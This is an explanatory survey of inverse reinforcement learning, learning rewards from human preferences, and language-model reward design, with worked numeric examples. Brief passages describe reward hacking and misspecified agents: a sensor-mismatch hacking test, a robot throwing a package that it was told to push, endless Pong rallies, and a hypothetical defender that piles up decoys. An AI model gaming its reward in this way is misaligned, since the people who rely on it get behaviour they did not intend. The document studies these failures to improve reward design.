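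### A probability for every reward

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, avoids choosing one reward and allows the expert to make mistakes. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the analyst assigns each possible reward a prior probability and updates it with every observed choice:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the expected return under R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The fraction is a behavioural model, an assumption about how an expert's reward leads to the expert's choices. In this model the expert chooses better actions more often, and σ sets the amount of noise. The expert almost always picks the best action when σ is close to zero and picks almost at random when σ is very large.

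Experts A and B disagreed about the crash score. For a drive with a 10% risk of a crash, A's value was 4 and B's was −11, and both valued parking at 0. Suppose an analyst thinks a driver is equally likely to have A's reward or B's, and then sees the driver set off once.

| σ | Chance of setting off under A's reward | Chance under B's reward | Probability of A's reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
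| 1 | 98% | 0.002% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 60% | 25% | 71% |
| 100 | 51% | 47% | 52% |

How strongly a trip supports one reward over another depends on how competent the analyst assumes the driver to be, and the same trip can be almost conclusive evidence or almost none. More trips help, and with σ at 10, three trips raise the probability of A's reward to 93%. But the formula contains only the ratio Q/σ, so a careless driver with strong preferences can make exactly the same choices as a careful driver with weak ones.

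Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. The preference for simple rewards therefore reflects what the analyst believes about the expert before seeing any data. Bayesian IRL makes this belief explicit, but it requires heavy computation because it has to find the best policy for every reward it samples.

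### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with records of real driving, which they call inherently noisy and imperfect. Like Abbeel and Ng, they match the expert's feature counts, but they add a rule for choosing among the many policies that do so. The rule is to take the most random one, because any other would build in regularities that the data do not require. In the form that Ziebart and others published in 2010, the problem is

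maximise E[−Σ_t γᵗ log π(a_t | s_t)] subject to μ(π) = μ(expert)

The quantity to maximise is the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's actions are. The solution has the same exponential form as the Bayesian model:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

The noise scale is now 1, so larger weights mean a more consistent expert. V is a "soft" value because every option contributes to it, not only the best one. The weights are the multipliers that enforce the match, one for each feature.

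Maximising the likelihood of the expert's recorded choices gives the same weights. The slope of the log-likelihood is

∇ log L(w) = μ(expert) − μ(π_w)

or the expert's feature counts minus the model's. The algorithm computes Q and V for the current weights by working backwards from later states, then works forwards to find how much of each feature the resulting policy accumulates. If the expert accumulates more of a feature than the model does, the algorithm raises its weight. When the counts agree the slope is zero and the search ends. The log-likelihood has no lesser peaks where the search could get stuck.

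### What a minute is worth

Suppose a toll road saves 10 minutes for £2, and drivers take it 70% of the time. Let w_t be the weight on a minute saved and w_c the weight on a pound spent. With the free road at zero, the model predicts

P(toll road) = exp(10w_t − 2w_c) / (1 + exp(10w_t − 2w_c))

Setting this to 0.7 gives

10w_t − 2w_c = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. If w_c is 0.1, then w_t is 0.105 and a minute is worth £1.05. If w_c is 1, a minute is worth £0.28. Observing a million more trips on the same road would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not reduce the number of solutions.

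Suppose drivers also face a road that saves 10 minutes for £4, and they take it 50% of the time. An even split means that the two options are equally good, so

10w_t − 4w_c = 0

Subtracting this from the first equation leaves 2w_c = 0.85, so w_c is 0.42, w_t is 0.17, and a minute is worth about 40 pence.

The algorithm reaches the same weights step by step. If both weights start at zero, the model predicts an even split on both roads. For the £2 road, this means an average of 5 minutes saved and £1 spent per trip, but the real averages are 7 minutes and £1.40. Its prediction for the £4 road is already correct. The first update raises the weight on time, but it also wrongly makes spending money slightly attractive, because drivers spent more than the model predicted. The model then predicts too many drivers on the £4 road, so later updates correct the weight on money.

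With these weights an analyst can predict how often drivers would use a road that nobody has built. The model predicts that drivers will take a road 70% of the time if it saves 20 minutes and costs £6. A table of copied choices has no entry for this road. The prediction depends on the weighted sum's assumption that every minute saved is worth 40 pence. The data show only that 10 minutes are worth £4, because both real roads saved exactly 10 minutes. Drivers who ignore savings of a minute or two would fit the data just as well.

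### Branching roads and gambles

The Bayesian and maximum-entropy models can disagree even when they use the same reward. Suppose three routes to a town are equally good, and two of them share a road before they split. In the Bayesian model, drivers at the start choose between two equally good roads, so the separate route gets half the traffic and each of the others gets a quarter. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, because the soft value of the shared road rises with the number of options beyond it. Rawat and Rust count this in favour of maximum entropy. An equal split seems right for three distinct routes, but if the shared road only divides into two lanes, the Bayesian prediction is more sensible. An analyst who uses the wrong model would attribute the difference in traffic to a preference that drivers don't have.

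The switch to causal entropy in 2010 fixed a different fault. The 2008 version maximised the randomness of whole trajectories, including chance events in the environment, which made the model's experts too fond of risk. Suppose one road is worth 0 for certain, and another is worth +2 or −2 with equal probability. Under the 2008 rule, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its return, so the good outcome counts for much more than the bad one. The model predicts that 79% of drivers will gamble. The causal version predicts 50%, because the two roads have the same expected return.

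### Separating the reward from the environment

Classic maximum-entropy IRL needs a list of all states, known transition probabilities and hand-picked features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so the reward can take almost any form. Guided cost learning (2016) estimates the model's term in the gradient from sampled runs and improves the policy only a little between reward updates. This made IRL practical for robots with continuous movements.

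Another approach from 2016, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. The agent earns reward for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. This method doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. But how often an expert reaches a situation depends partly on the environment, so the learned reward reflects the environment as well as the expert's aims. The agent can therefore fail if the environment changes, which removes the main reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions.

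Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial IRL, published in 2017, to separate the two. As Rawat and Rust set it out, the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Adversarial IRL trains two networks, one for the reward g and one for a function h. The terms γh(s′) − h(s) have exactly the form that Ng, Harada and Russell showed can be added to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Adversarial IRL learns these terms so that the analyst can remove them and keep g.

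When the agent acts just like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so D is ½ everywhere and f equals log π(a | s). For a maximum-entropy expert, log π(a | s) is Q(s, a) − V(s). If each action has only one possible result, this equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the expert's true reward. So g = r and h = V is a solution, which is why the method can work.

Fu and colleagues proved that g then equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that each action in a given state always has the same result and the reward depends only on the state. In their test, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. An agent trained on the recovered reward learned a new way to crawl, while one trained by generative adversarial imitation failed completely.

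Many rewards in this field do not meet these conditions. The CAGE 2 penalty for restoring a machine and the toll in the driving example both depend on the action taken. When rewards depend on actions, a change in h can offset a change in g, so the split is no longer unique. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments. The study avoids this problem by setting the reward for "stop reading" to zero. That is a reasonable assumption for a reader, but a defender or an intensive care doctor has no comparable option.

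### A return to linear programming

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) returned to Ng and Russell's formulation, which is convex, so any local optimum is also global. Most later methods search for a local optimum, so they are not certain to converge and an analysis can be hard to reproduce. This is a serious problem for psychologists and neuroscientists who base further experiments on the inferred reward. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the problem for a standard solver and automated the choice of λ. When λ is above a certain value, which was 2 in the two-room example, the solver returns a reward of zero everywhere. Their procedure looks for a value just below this threshold, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

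On a 16 by 16 grid, the solver took 1.65 seconds. The reward it recovered had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward (1 would be a perfect match in direction), and the best action under the recovered reward was the true best action in 94% of cells. Zhu and colleagues tested the solver under ideal conditions by giving it the expert's full and optimal policy.

Zhu and colleagues also adapt the method to experts who seem to contradict themselves. If an animal runs left for water and later right for food, there may be no single reward that makes both choices optimal, and the original method tends to return a reward of zero. They therefore divide the recording into periods and infer a separate reward for each. A person or another algorithm has to decide where each period begins, which means assuming that the expert's goal changed, when the expert might have made a mistake.

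### The economists' version

Economists had worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that the field's standard model leads to the same choice probabilities as maximum-entropy IRL. In the economists' model, a person's reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a). The person knows ε, which might reflect something like being late for a meeting, but the analyst does not. The person always takes the best option, but the choices look random to the analyst because ε is hidden. If ε follows the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the model gives exactly the exponential formula.

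Bayesian IRL therefore treats the 30% of trips on which drivers avoid the £2 toll road as errors, maximum-entropy IRL treats them as randomness that the features don't explain, and the economists treat them as sensible decisions made for private reasons. The weights from the toll example are the same in each case, but the right policy for an agent depends on which explanation is correct. The toll road is better by 0.85 under those weights, so an agent that maximises the reward takes it on every trip. The agent drives better than the people it learned from if the 30% were errors, but makes the wrong choice on 30% of trips if those drivers had good reasons, and the records would be identical in both cases.

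The economists' methods also save computing time. IRL algorithms normally solve the whole decision problem again for each candidate reward. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that an analyst can avoid most of this repeated work by first estimating how often people choose each action in each state. In 2025, Kang and colleagues published a method that does not need this estimate. It uses neural networks and needs no model of the environment, but the analyst must already know the reward of one action in each state.

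The economic literature is also more explicit about beliefs. Analysts usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities of their actions' outcomes. Methods that need no model of the environment still rely on this assumption. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who concluded that servers play below their best because they misjudge how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The researchers could detect this mistake because they knew the reward was winning the game. If the reward were unknown, the same servers would simply appear to like certain serves. Likewise, a network defender who overestimates attackers may restore machines too often, and an analyst would conclude that the defender hardly minds restoring them.

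### Assumptions about the expert's competence

| Method | How the analyst arrives at a reward or policy | Assumption about the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming with a margin | Largest margin, few non-zero rewards | Takes the best action in every state |
| Matching feature counts | Any policy with the expert's counts | Performs well enough to be worth equalling |
| Bayesian IRL | Prior, updated by each choice | Prefers better actions, with a set amount of error |
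| Maximum entropy | Highest likelihood | Prefers better actions; consistency comes from the data |
| Adversarial IRL | Discriminator cannot tell agent from expert | As for maximum entropy |
| Dynamic discrete choice | Highest likelihood | Takes the best action, given private reasons and correct beliefs |

In chess an analyst could check these assumptions, because the rules define winning. Rawat and Rust note that programs now beat every human player, so people evidently do not play optimally. An analyst could measure how far a grandmaster's moves fall short and set the noise accordingly. This check is not possible in network defence. An expert defender who often restores machines that look clean may have a bad habit or a well-judged dislike of risk, and the analyst could not tell which without the standard that IRL was supposed to supply. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe methods that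 reduce an unreliable expert's influence on training, but these depend on someone's judgement of how reliable the expert is. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, and that the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is very complex.

A wrong behavioural model can change the exchange rates considerably. Suppose that on 30% of trips in the toll example, drivers followed the signs to the toll road without looking at the price. To produce the same totals, they must have chosen the £2 road 57% of the time and the £4 road 29% of the time on the remaining trips. With the same equations, a minute is then worth about 25 pence instead of 40, even though both models fit the recorded choices perfectly.

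Using recordings from several experts adds another difficulty, because the algorithms above normally treat them as the work of one person. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of choices by experts A and B at a crash risk of 10%, where A always drives and B always parks. The pooled data show driving half the time. Under the maximum-entropy model, an even split means that driving and parking have the same expected score. If a safe drive scores 10 and parking scores 0, a crash must therefore score −90. An agent trained with these scores would be indifferent between driving and parking at this risk, although A and B each had a firm preference.

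## Inferring the reward from what experts say

People can often tell which of two results is better even when they could not produce either one or put a number on the difference. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody could demonstrate a backflip with that body, and it was unclear how to write a reward for one. Members of the team watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

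Inverse reinforcement learning needs an expert who performs the task well. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that people rarely give robots good demonstrations, because remote control is difficult, robots can have many joints and people have cognitive limits. Comparing outcomes doesn't require skill at the task, so a manager who has never stopped a cyberattack can still say which of two incident reports describes the worse week.

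The analyst still has to infer a reward from the experts' answers, though, which again requires a behavioural model, this time one that links what experts want to what they say.

### Comparing two runs

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If G₁ and G₂ are the sums of the rewards in two runs, then

P(person prefers run 1) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

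Only the gap between the two returns matters.

| Gap in return | Predicted preference for the better run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The toll-road model was also a Bradley-Terry model, with drivers choosing between two roads instead of two clips.

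To infer a reward, engineers train a reward model, a network that gives each step a number, so that the recorded answers become as probable as possible. They minimise the loss

loss = −Σ log P(the run that the person preferred)

Suppose the reward model scores run 1 higher than run 2 by 1. An answer in favour of run 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, and an answer in favour of run 2 adds 1.31. An answer for run 1 also pushes the gap up by 0.27, the probability the model gave to an answer for run 2. An answer for run 2 pushes the gap down by 0.73, the probability the model gave to an answer for run 1. If 73 of 100 answers favour run 1, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. If 90 do, the gap grows to about 2.2.

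For a single pair of runs, the size of the gap is thus inferred entirely from how often the answers conflict, which is a problem when they never do. Experts A and B both prefer a safe drive to parking and parking to a crash, and with gaps of 10, 50 or 200, the model predicts that they will practically always say so. Comparisons of single outcomes would therefore not reveal whether a crash scores −50 or −200. A better question compares ten trips, one of which ends in a crash, with ten days in the garage, because A would choose the trips and B the garage. Comparisons can show how much an expert weighs one outcome against another only if the runs contain that trade-off, and clips of one or two seconds seldom do.

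### Learning while the agent practises

Christiano and colleagues had the agent practise on the rewards predicted by a reward model while, at the same time, people compared clips of the agent's recent behaviour and the reward model learned from their answers. People could also call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. The reward model did not learn from pairs that people could not compare. A typical answer took three to five seconds.

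The program chose the pairs by training several reward models on different samples of the answers and looking for clips on which the models disagreed. The method was crude and made results worse in some tasks, but choosing informative pairs is important because a choice between two runs conveys at most one bit, while a demonstration reveals a choice at every step. Bıyık therefore selects the questions whose answers should be most informative, and also lets people rank several runs or state how strongly they prefer one.

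The method worked well on eight simulated robot tasks that already had a reward. With 700 human comparisons, agents that never saw this reward performed nearly as well as agents trained on it. In one task, people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their answers guided learning better than the existing reward's bonus for standing upright.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed a comparable one trained on the game's own score.

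The timing of the questions also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only from early play, so it gave poor guidance once the agent's behaviour changed.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to compare consistently. In the robot tasks, reward models also learned much better from comparisons, even when a program supplied exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. In Atari, neither method was consistently better. Developers have since used human comparisons to train chatbots, an approach known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

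### Slips and circular preferences

In the Bradley-Terry model, people make many mistakes when two runs are close and almost none when the gap is large. But a tired person can press the wrong button on an easy question too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

P′ = 0.05 + 0.9P

With the allowance for slips, the predicted probability that an expert picks the option with the higher estimated reward never exceeds 95%. Under the original formula, one slip on a pair whose estimated rewards differ by 10 adds 10 to the loss, as much as 32 correct answers combined on pairs that differ by 1. With the allowance, the same slip adds only 3.

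A more basic criticism is that people's preferences may not come from one fixed utility function. The model gives every run a single score, so the differences between scores add up. If people prefer X to Y 73% of the time and Y to Z 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer X to Z 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Groups can produce such circles even when every member is consistent. Suppose three managers compare a strict, a cheap and a quiet way of defending a network:

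- the first ranks them strict, cheap, quiet
- the second ranks them cheap, quiet, strict
- the third ranks them quiet, strict, cheap.

Two of the three prefer strict to cheap, two prefer cheap to quiet, and two prefer quiet to strict. A reward model trained on their pooled answers gives all three options the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses the Bradley-Terry model for some of its tests but notes that it can be limiting, and cites a detailed critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

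### Judging results or decisions

The model also assumes that people add up the rewards within a clip and ignore what would happen next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no points. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped and loses a few points. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would surely prefer the second.

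They propose that people judge regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Where each action has only one possible result,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the expected return from a state if the agent acts optimally from then on. The preference model is the same as before, with minus the regret in place of the return. Take an agent that loses 1 point per move and starts five moves from its goal. Two moves towards the goal leave it three moves away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two moves away from the goal leave it seven moves away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips cost 2 points, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the agent that approached the goal.

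When chance plays a part, regret depends on the decision, not on luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket at bad odds and wins has a high return but also some regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer based on either return or regret, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

In a grid-world task, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did and led to policies closer to what people wanted. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes summed reward as somewhat appealing because it makes learning simpler. Calculating regret requires finding the optimal behaviour for each candidate reward.

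*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge regret but engineers assume they judge summed reward. The network then learns each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If each action has only one possible result and rewards are not discounted, the advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based hint, as in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In principle, the agent can still find the best policy in the same environment, but the hint may mislead it in a different one.

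Knox and colleagues point out that the regret model also assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less true where they have less expertise. This weakness matters a great deal when no agreed best strategy exists. For example, a network manager may know that a leak is worse than a restart without knowing which of two responses to an alert was wiser.

### Draft rewards

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward that an expert has already written as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that the expert had certain environments in mind and chose a reward that worked well in them.

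In one example, an engineer designs a robot to reach a target by crossing lawns and dirt paths. The engineer's draft reward function favours fast arrival and penalises walking on grass. It does not mention lava, because the engineer never expected any. A robot that follows the draft literally may therefore walk straight through lava.

Let w be the true weights, and let μ(draft) be the feature counts that an agent accumulates in the training environment when it follows the draft. The probability that a designer with true weights w would write this draft is

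P(draft | w) ∝ exp(β w · μ(draft))

The product w · μ(draft) is the true return of the behaviour that the draft produces. A draft is therefore probable if it led to good behaviour in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at choosing drafts. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w | draft) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · μ(draft)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · μ(d)) over every draft d the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would require finding the best behaviour for each draft, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation amounts to treating the draft's behaviour as β demonstrations from the designer and applying maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to them.

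The training map has no lava, so the lava count in μ is zero for every possible draft. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in each term of Z, and has no effect on the result. The agent learns a good deal about grass, but its beliefs about lava don't change.

This uncertainty makes the agent avoid risks only if it plans cautiously. Suppose the lava weight could be −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and a detour around one square of lava loses 1 point. The average weight is 0, so an agent that maximises average reward walks through the lava. An agent that considers the worst case compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 1 and takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, such as judging each state or each whole trajectory by its worst case.

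Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. Agents that treated the draft as evidence entered lava much less often than agents that took it literally. The method also helped against a form of reward hacking. In that test, two sensors gave matching readings for every training square, but on the test map one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious agent went to a target that both sensors identified.

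The advantage shrank in a harder version, where a classifier had to identify the terrain and sometimes mistook lava for the target. No people took part in these tests, and in the simplest ones the drafts were random. The experiments therefore show that the calculation works if designers behave as assumed, but not whether real designers behave that way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution also has a drawback, because an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest asking the designer about features that the draft leaves open, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up. In some tasks, though, no option is clearly cautious. For instance, a defender that plans for the worst might restore a new server that holds medical records at every false alarm, which could be unsafe because doctors need those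 records.

### One draft for each environment

Designers usually tune one reward until it works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate draft for each environment. They assume that each draft depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the probabilities multiply:

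P(w | all drafts) ∝ P(w) × P(draft 1 | w) × P(draft 2 | w) × …

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each square of dirt it crosses, and a designer has to choose the penalty for a square of grass. On one map, the robot should cross three squares of dirt to avoid one of grass, and the designer gets this behaviour with a penalty of 100. On another map, the robot should cross the grass because the way round has six squares of dirt, and a penalty of 2 achieves this. The behaviour on the first map shows only that the penalty should be at least 3, and the behaviour on the second that it should be at most 6, so any value between 3 and 6 works on both. Averaging the designer's two numbers would give 51, which would send the robot the wrong way on the second map.

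Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who set rewards for a grid world and 60 who set them for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Each participant used sliders to set the reward weights, once with a separate reward for each environment and once with a single reward for all of them. Setting separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. In new environments, the shortfall from the best possible return was 69.8% smaller with the reward inferred from the separate ones than with the single reward.

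In further tests, the division helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. Maps with only two types posed trivial trade-offs, and those with all five were each as hard as the whole problem. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

However, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path that a hidden reference reward produced and asked them to reproduce it, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted. This was a fair way to compare two methods of setting weights, but an expert who is unsure which path is best has a harder task. If that expert changes standards from one map to the next, the drafts no longer describe a single reward.

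### Comparing imagined outcomes

All these methods need an environment in which an agent can act, which is a problem if trying things out is dangerous or the simulator is very slow. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, from September 2026, presents EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which uses questions about imagined outcomes instead.

EARS has two stages. In the first, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the task, discard whatever they cannot measure with the available data, and turn the rest into short programs that each calculate one reward feature. For a pandemic, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The stakeholder model also estimates a plausible range for each feature over a whole run.

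In the second stage, EARS draws totals at random from these ranges to create imagined runs. An expert might compare a run with a few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown to one with more cases under looser rules. The two runs in a pair differ in at most two features, which makes the questions similar to the trade-off questions that Keeney recommended in 1975. EARS picks pairs that the rewards fitting the earlier answers would rank differently, and fits a weighted sum to all the answers. Nobody has to run the simulator, but some of the imagined runs may be physically impossible.

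The three tests involved setting pandemic rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and controlling a fleet of cars on a highway. In one of the two reference rewards for the pandemic, an extra 1% of the population in critical condition is as bad as the strictest lockdown. To score an inferred reward, the experimenters ranked 500 simulated runs by it and by the reference reward. The score is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

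With 2,000 answers generated from the reference reward with Bradley-Terry noise, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 in the pandemic test and 0.74 and 0.71 in the insulin test. The reference rewards cannot be applied directly to imagined runs, so the experimenters generated the answers using a substitute they had fitted to the same runs they later used for scoring. This may have slightly inflated the scores.

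The other tests started from a written description of the goals, like one a careful person might produce. A language model read the description and, depending on the condition, either wrote a reward directly or answered EARS's questions.

| Reference reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: critical cases, strictness and stability of rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin: mainly health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
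| Insulin: mainly cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Highway: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Highway: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The largest gain came with the first insulin reward, although the results of direct prompting varied widely there (standard error 0.29 over three runs). Describing the goals in more detail did not reliably help direct prompting, which with this reward scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with a very precise one.

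EARS also failed in some cases, most clearly on the highway. It did poorly on the other pandemic reward too, which adds a penalty for tightening the rules while infections are low. On that reward, EARS scored only 0.32 even when the language model answered from the precise description, but 0.73 when the reference reward supplied the answers. The features were evidently good enough for a much better reward, so most of the loss probably came from the language model's answers.

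No human expert answered any of the questions. A language model also wrote the realistic descriptions, by filling in a template from a summary of the reference reward. It is still unclear whether doctors could make sense of imagined patients, some of whom could not exist.

### Turning descriptions into code

A language model can also write a reward and revise it based on the results. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, established this approach for robots. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a repeated cycle in which a language model writes several reward functions as code, software trains an agent on each, and the language model revises the best one using statistics on its terms. The result is ordinary code, so an expert can read and edit it like a reward written by hand.

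Eureka's language model receives statistics but does not observe an agent's behaviour. In one test, a simulated humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead. Because the package reached the target, the problem did not show up in the statistics.

The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues presented in June 2026, adds a model that can interpret video. Each round has these steps:

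1. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, or revises the subtasks from the previous round.
2. It writes several reward functions, with a term for each subtask.
3. The system trains an agent on each reward function and records videos of its behaviour.
4. The model scores each subtask in the videos and explains what went wrong.
5. The system keeps the reward function with the best average score, and the model revises it in the next round.

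In the package task, the robot at first pushed the box with its chest. The model detected that the hands had little contact with the box and rewrote the reward so that forward movement counted only while both hands touched the box. The robot was already delivering the package every time by an early round, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the later rounds.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop tasks: followed instruction | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: followed instruction |
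|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, detailed | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

On the four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka. The human-written rewards succeeded 8% of the time. Most of the improvement in following instructions came from watching the videos. In a test on two of the tasks, adding this step to Eureka's loop raised the score from 0.35 to 0.82.

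The comparison with human-written rewards is less impressive than it looks. Those rewards came with the benchmarks, and Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions themselves, so the original designers could not have rewarded the details in them. A language model also scored how well the instructions were followed. The results show that using one model's judgement of the videos can lead to high scores from another model, and it seems likely but not certain that people would agree with those scores.

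Each candidate reward also requires a full training run. With one candidate per round instead of eight, success on the same two tasks fell from 100% to 20%. Repeated training is feasible in a fast simulator but not with patients.

### Asking for a proactive defender

Instructions in network defence are usually vaguer than telling a robot to push a box with both hands, which it either does or does not do. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Their defender protects a simulated network of 15 machines by placing decoys, which look like real machines to an attacker. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a reward table written by security experts and asked it to make the defender more proactive, then asked for a version in which placing decoys still carried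 a penalty.

| Defender's action | Experts | Claude: proactive | Claude: proactive, decoys cost something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20 | −5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10 | −10 |

Claude's tables also include smaller amounts that recur at later steps. The word "proactive" turned a penalty of 20 into a reward of 20, and one more request turned it into a penalty of 5. Each number is a reasonable reading of the request, but the language model chose how much a decoy counts relative to a successful attack, because nobody had stated it. Giving the defender 20 per decoy also rewards it for being busy, whether or not the decoys stop anyone.

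Mukherjee and colleagues had Claude rewrite the scores for the attacker's moves as well, for a "stealthy" and an "aggressive" attacker. They trained a defender on each of the nine combinations and measured how long the attacker took to do damage. In 95% of episodes, it needed more than this number of steps:

| Scores for the attacker's moves | Experts' defender | Proactive | Proactive, decoys cost something |
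|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

They conclude that a network should use the experts' defender against an ordinary attacker and the proactive defender with costly decoys against a stealthy or aggressive one. But the attacker followed the same fixed procedure in all nine cases, and only the scores used to train the defender changed. The test therefore compares nine rewards against one attacker and provides no evidence about different kinds of attacker. The best reward came from Claude, with 18 steps compared with 15 for the experts' own, but this lead is uncertain because each figure depends on the two or three fastest attacks in 50 episodes.

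Mukherjee and colleagues did not use an automatic loop, though they suggest one as a next step. Such a loop would need a score for choosing between rewards. If the score were the number of steps before the first damage, it would leave out the cost of decoys, and the loop could produce a defender that fills the network with them.

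## Do experts' numbers express what the experts mean?

Experts who write a reward choose its numbers one at a time, but together the numbers imply decisions that the experts may never have considered. In the driving example, expert A's crash score of −50 implies accepting up to one crash in 6 drives, and expert B's score of −200 implies up to one in 21. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway on average, these limits equal one crash every 55 km for A and one every 205 km for B.

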